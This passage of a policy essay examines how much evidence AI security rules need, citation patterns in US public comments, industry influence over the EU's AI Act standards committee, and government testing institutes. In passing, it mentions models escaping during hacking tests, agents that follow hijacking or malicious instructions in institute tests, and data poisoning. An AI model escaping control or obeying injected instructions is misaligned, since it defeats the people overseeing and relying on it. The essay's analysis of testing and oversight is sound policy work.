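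EU courts accept precaution more openly. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a drug company challenged a ban on an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster. The EU feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, but scientists hadn't proved that they would. The court upheld the ban. It ruled that the EU institutions needn't wait for conclusive proof, but must carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as possible and can't act on a purely hypothetical risk. A measure must also be proportionate, going no further than its aim requires.

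Neither system requires a particular probability. If the European Commission restricted a model because of one unexplained test result, the company could argue that the assessment was not thorough enough. The Commission would have a stronger case if several tests pointed to the same danger and it had explained why a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

### A report, a test or a ban

The amount of evidence a rule needs depends mainly on what it makes people do. The table applies the formula to three rules about the same risk, using invented costs and effects.

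| Duty | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Threshold if harm is $400 million | Threshold if harm is $4 billion | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report incidents | $2 million | 5% | 9% | 1% | A plausible way for the harm to happen, or a few cases |
| Test before release | $60 million | 50% | 23% | 3% | A demonstrated attack, and a test that gives repeatable results |
| Ban the model | $2 billion | 90% | 85% | 36% | Large marginal harm, milder measures that fail, and a ban that others can't easily get around |

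The reporting duty is justified at a low probability even though it prevents little harm, and the formula undervalues it by leaving out what officials learn from the reports. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the $400 million risk is real. That justifies reporting but not testing. A year later, the reports show a pattern of incidents that is three times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, which justifies testing too. If the reports had instead made the risk look less likely, officials could have dropped the matter after spending $2 million.

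A rule that requires companies to test their models needs evidence about both the risk and the test. If two competent testers get different results for the same model, companies will pay for results that nobody can use. Legislators could fund work on the test first and require companies to use it once the results are repeatable.

A broad ban needs the most evidence because it gives up every benefit of the model and may only move users to a similar model from another country. A narrow ban can need much less. For example, forbidding companies to run hacking tests on computers connected to the open internet might cost $5 million and prevent 80% of the harm from escapes. If that harm were $400 million, the ban would be worth its cost when the probability of the harm was above about 1.5%, a lower threshold than for the reporting duty.

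## Who supplies the evidence, and who writes the rules?

An official weighing a testing rule for AI agents needs to know how often attacks work, what the tests cost and whether companies can run them. Much of that information belongs to the companies the rule would bind. In the United States, anyone can read most of what companies and others send to federal agencies about a proposed rule. In Europe, outsiders usually can't find out who asked for a clause in a draft standard, or why.

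### What do people cite when they write to an agency?

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected the public comments on 40 federal dockets about AI from ten agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information, such as the January 2026 request about AI agents. The researchers included only dockets that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Of the 13,698 comments they began with, 2,664 remained after they removed mass-campaign copies, supplementary attachments, and comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals.

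A language model then extracted the citations. To check it, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found 90% of the sentences that contained a citation, and 82% of the sentences it picked out did contain one. The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, mostly with fixed rules and database searches. A second model looked up 2,714 sources that the rules couldn't place. The researchers accepted its answers for the half where its confidence was high and classified the rest themselves. In a sample of 623 accepted answers, 620 were right.

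Longer comments cite more sources, so the comparison holds length constant. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. The table gives each group's rate as a multiple of the business rate, and "ns" marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
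| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6 (ns) | 1.2 (ns) |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 (ns) |
| Trade groups | 1.7 | 1.1 (ns) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

According to the abstract, universities, government bodies and civil society all cited more research and more legal sources than businesses did. The table supports this for research, but only civil society and trade groups clearly cited more law than businesses. The trade groups' high rate suggests that some companies leave the legal argument to their association. If so, the business figures understate what industry as a whole submits.

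About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed. No group relied on preprints significantly more than another once the researchers adjusted for differences between organisations.

More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. Universities had written 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses, so Tran and colleagues' figures don't support a statement they make that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses do stand out for citing their own preprints, which made up 64% of their citations to their own research, compared with 39% for universities.

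Tran and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction between "honest brokers", who widen a regulator's range of options, and "issue advocates", who narrow it. They place civil society in the first group and business in the second. A count of citations isn't enough to support this, because a campaign group could cite 30 papers that all favour one policy, and a company could describe its own test results in detail without citing anything. The dockets also cover AI policy in general, so the pattern may be different for security.

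### Did the evidence change anything?

The study acknowledges that it can't show who influenced the outcome. It didn't examine how commenters used each citation, and many of the dockets never led to a regulation to compare with the comments.

Earlier research, which Tran and colleagues summarise, is mixed. Studies from 1998 and 2002 found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters. Later work with more data found that agencies do respond to comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued data and technical recommendations, both of which a company can supply without citing any sources.

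Even a mention in the final rule is weak evidence that a comment influenced it. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record they can defend in court, which fits the Supreme Court's requirement that an agency explain its reasoning.

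Companies also reach officials outside the comment process, by lobbying, testifying to Congress and talking to the press. An executive order requires no public comments, and the adviser who reportedly narrowed the June 2026 order on frontier models did so in private.

### Who sits on the European committee?

JTC 21, which is writing the AI Act's standards, has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). National standards bodies appoint most of them. No public list gives their employers, so both available counts have gaps.

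The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the AI standards committee in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Kroet (2025) reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that 55% of them came from companies or consultancies. The group put academics at 16% and civil society at 9% in a question that the European Commission answered in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). But the 143 are less than half of the committee, and some members are easier to find than others. For example, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes an Oracle executive who had written on LinkedIn about the company's role in AI standards.

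The other count comes from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent to members in March 2025. The European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The full results are on a platform that requires a login.

Both counts could be accurate, because a self-employed consultant who advises AI companies might appear as an "independent" in the questionnaire and as a consultant in the campaigners' count. To settle the matter, someone would have to publish who pays each expert.

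### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice has held, the Commission must make sure their drafting is open and accountable. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September, and the Commission replied in February 2026.

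| What the complainant wanted | How the Commission answered |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the experts' affiliations | It doesn't hold them; the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert |
| Make consultants declare their interests and clients | Conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would shut out AI providers |
| Publish minutes and working documents | Drafts are not yet law, and disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests |
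| Balance the membership better | Industry's role is central, but the EU funds other groups and asks for reports on participation |

The second answer misses part of the request. Requiring consultants to name their clients would exclude nobody, unlike a ban on everyone with a conflict of interest, which would indeed exclude the people who build AI systems. The first answer is also less complete than it looks, because according to the same reply, five officials in the AI Office can open JTC 21's folders. Those folders may not list employers, but the Commission could ask the standards bodies to collect that information.

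The European Commission had stronger evidence for its claim that it supervised the content of the standards. Seven of its officials were registered as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed every draft. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fit together. Their checklist includes whether the tests in a standard are reproducible.

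In April 2026 Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, replied in a letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that important questions remained. Anjinho pointed out that the Court had ordered access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants, a question the Commission had treated as closed.

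In a decision on 25 November, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. But Anjinho encouraged it to use its existing means to make those bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later the European Ombudsman announced the outcome as a request for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed. The Commission doesn't have to comply, because the Ombudsman can't issue binding orders.

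### How does a committee agree?

Standards committees work by consensus, which means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, and experts seldom vote while drafting.

Suppose a draft standard requires testers to assume an attacker who has seen the training data. An expert from an AI company objects that this would double the cost of testing. The chair asks for alternative wording, and two meetings pass without agreement. At the third, someone proposes adding "where appropriate", and nobody objects. The company gets this change without a majority because its expert can attend all three meetings and keep objecting. A university researcher who missed the third meeting would find the new words in the next draft, with no explanation they could show to anyone outside the group.

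Opponents of a change can use the same method, so consensus doesn't favour industry by design, but it does favour those who can keep taking part. ITU finds that civil society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to do so.

If an organisation pays an expert €600 a day to work one day a week on one standard, it spends about €28,000 a year before travel. Covering all ten AI standards would cost about €280,000 a year. A large AI company might pay one senior engineer more than that. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on standards of every kind.

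The EU also supports groups for consumers (€1.37 million a year), the environment (€833,000) and small firms (€1.65 million). The European Commission says this funding covers most of their costs. In JTC 21, the small-firms group chairs the working group on risk management and quality management, the consumer group has experts in every working group, and the environmental group seems only to follow the work. ETUC convened its own task force to agree comments when those two drafts went to an internal ballot, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Groups like these can comment, but only the national bodies can vote.

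### Why so few security researchers?

None of these groups specialises in attacking machine-learning models. Most such specialists are in universities and companies. Academics from all disciplines made up 16% of identified members, so few members were probably security researchers.

Academics have little to gain from joining. Universities promote people for papers and grants, and standards don't name the people who wrote them. JTC 21's rules also hinder publishing. Members shouldn't share working documents outside the standards bodies, and they assign the rights to exploit their contributions to CEN-CENELEC, though they may still use their own text if this doesn't harm the joint work. A researcher who found that a draft test misses an obvious attack could raise it in the committee, but couldn't publish a paper quoting the draft clause.

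The timing doesn't suit researchers either. The quality management standard took about as long as a doctorate. In that time, a researcher might publish several papers, each breaking a published defence, before the committee agrees on what an acceptable defence is.

A committee without attackers may set tests that its members already know how to pass. This can happen without bad faith, because an engineer who has spent years building a product will naturally think first of the failures it has had.

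### Capture or expertise?

Regulatory capture means that an industry steers the rules meant for it to its own advantage. Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, makes that charge, saying that "Big Tech is effectively setting its own rules" and that the companies favour light rules that are hard to enforce.

The argument for involving industry is that only people who build AI systems know what can be implemented. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical staff and industry experience, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. This argument has considerable merit. Someone who has never run a training pipeline might require a company to check every record by hand, which would be impossible with a billion records. A standard written without industry would probably contain rules that companies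 couldn't follow.

But knowing what is feasible is different from deciding what is worth the cost. A builder can say that a test for poisoning takes four days and $30,000 of computing. The people who bear the risk should also have a say in whether credit applicants deserve that protection. Builders also have a reason to overstate the cost, and other members can check the figure only if they have comparable systems.

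Neither side has proved its case about JTC 21. A large industry presence shows that companies had the opportunity to weaken a standard, but the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, argues that even a rule that matches an industry's wishes isn't proof of capture. It might be a sensible rule. A researcher would need to see who proposed each change, what reasons they gave and how the committee responded. For an American docket, part of that record is public, which is why a team at the University of Washington could count 2,664 comments. JTC 21's record is in minutes and comment files that outsiders can't open, so they can neither confirm capture nor rule it out.

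The Commission's review is a limited safeguard. Officials compare a draft standard with the law, and Article 15 of the AI Act requires "appropriate" measures. They could reject a standard that ignored data poisoning, but they would find it much harder to spot that the committee had dropped a stronger test after one company objected.

### Can government testers fill the gap?

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI institutes in November 2023, partly so that officials would no longer have to rely on what companies told them. The institutes employ people who can attack a model and have no product to sell. Their best contribution is probably the hijacking tests of January 2025, which showed how much weaker an agent looked against attacks written for it. A company has little reason to publish such a result about its own model.

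They could run those tests because the model was already on sale. Outsiders can also test open models, because anyone can download the weights. In September 2025 CAISI, the American institute, tested open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models.

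An institute needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. The developer can decide when testing starts, how long it lasts, whether the safeguards are switched off and how much testers learn about the model's training. The American order of June 2026 allows 30 days, which is enough for many automated tests but too short for a study like the eight-week trial with novices.

Depending on companies for access can also affect what an institute says. If testers publish a harsh report and the company then gives them less time with its next model, they learn to be careful. Outsiders could not easily detect this, because a softened report looks much like a favourable one. Institutes also answer to ministers. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, so for a time standards committees and the public could not see its results, even though they were independent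 of the companies.

The EU's AI Office is in a stronger legal position, since it can now demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a provider that refuses, but it still needs staff who can use that access well. A regulator without skilled testers will end up relying on the company's account, as will an institute that has skilled testers but no legal powers.

### What would help?

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Standards bodies could publish each expert's employer, and each consultant's clients, without excluding anyone. They could also publish a table of the comments on each draft and what the committee did with them, attributing each comment to an organisation rather than an individual. Some experts might then speak less freely in meetings, which is a reason to keep the discussions private. The standards bodies could still sell the finished text, though the court rulings on access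 have already weakened that business.

In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC goes further by proposing a law. BEUC says the European system has produced over 3,600 harmonised standards in three decades but is ill-equipped for newer risks such as AI. The law would aim to give underrepresented groups influence over standards, not just participation. It could also make disclosure a condition of writing standards for the EU, whereas the Ombudsman can only suggest it.

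Funding would do more than disclosure to bring in security researchers. The EU could pay universities for the time their staff spend on a committee, and standards bodies could credit researchers for the tests they write and let them publish. At €28,000 a year for each expert, ten attack specialists would cost €280,000, far less than the trial with novices. The committee could ask them to try to break each proposed test before adopting it.

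American agencies could ask commenters to state who funded the research they cite and whether the data are available. These disclosures would be most useful from the 38 organisations that cite their own work heavily and from companies that refer to internal tests. A regulator can't give much weight to a success rate if the commenter won't show how it was measured.

*AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide agenda, recommends more auditing, which would reduce the need to rely on companies' own claims. More auditing would also shift influence to auditors, and some of the people who wrote the agenda work for a company that sells audits. A committee deciding how often companies need an audit should know which of its members would get the auditing work.
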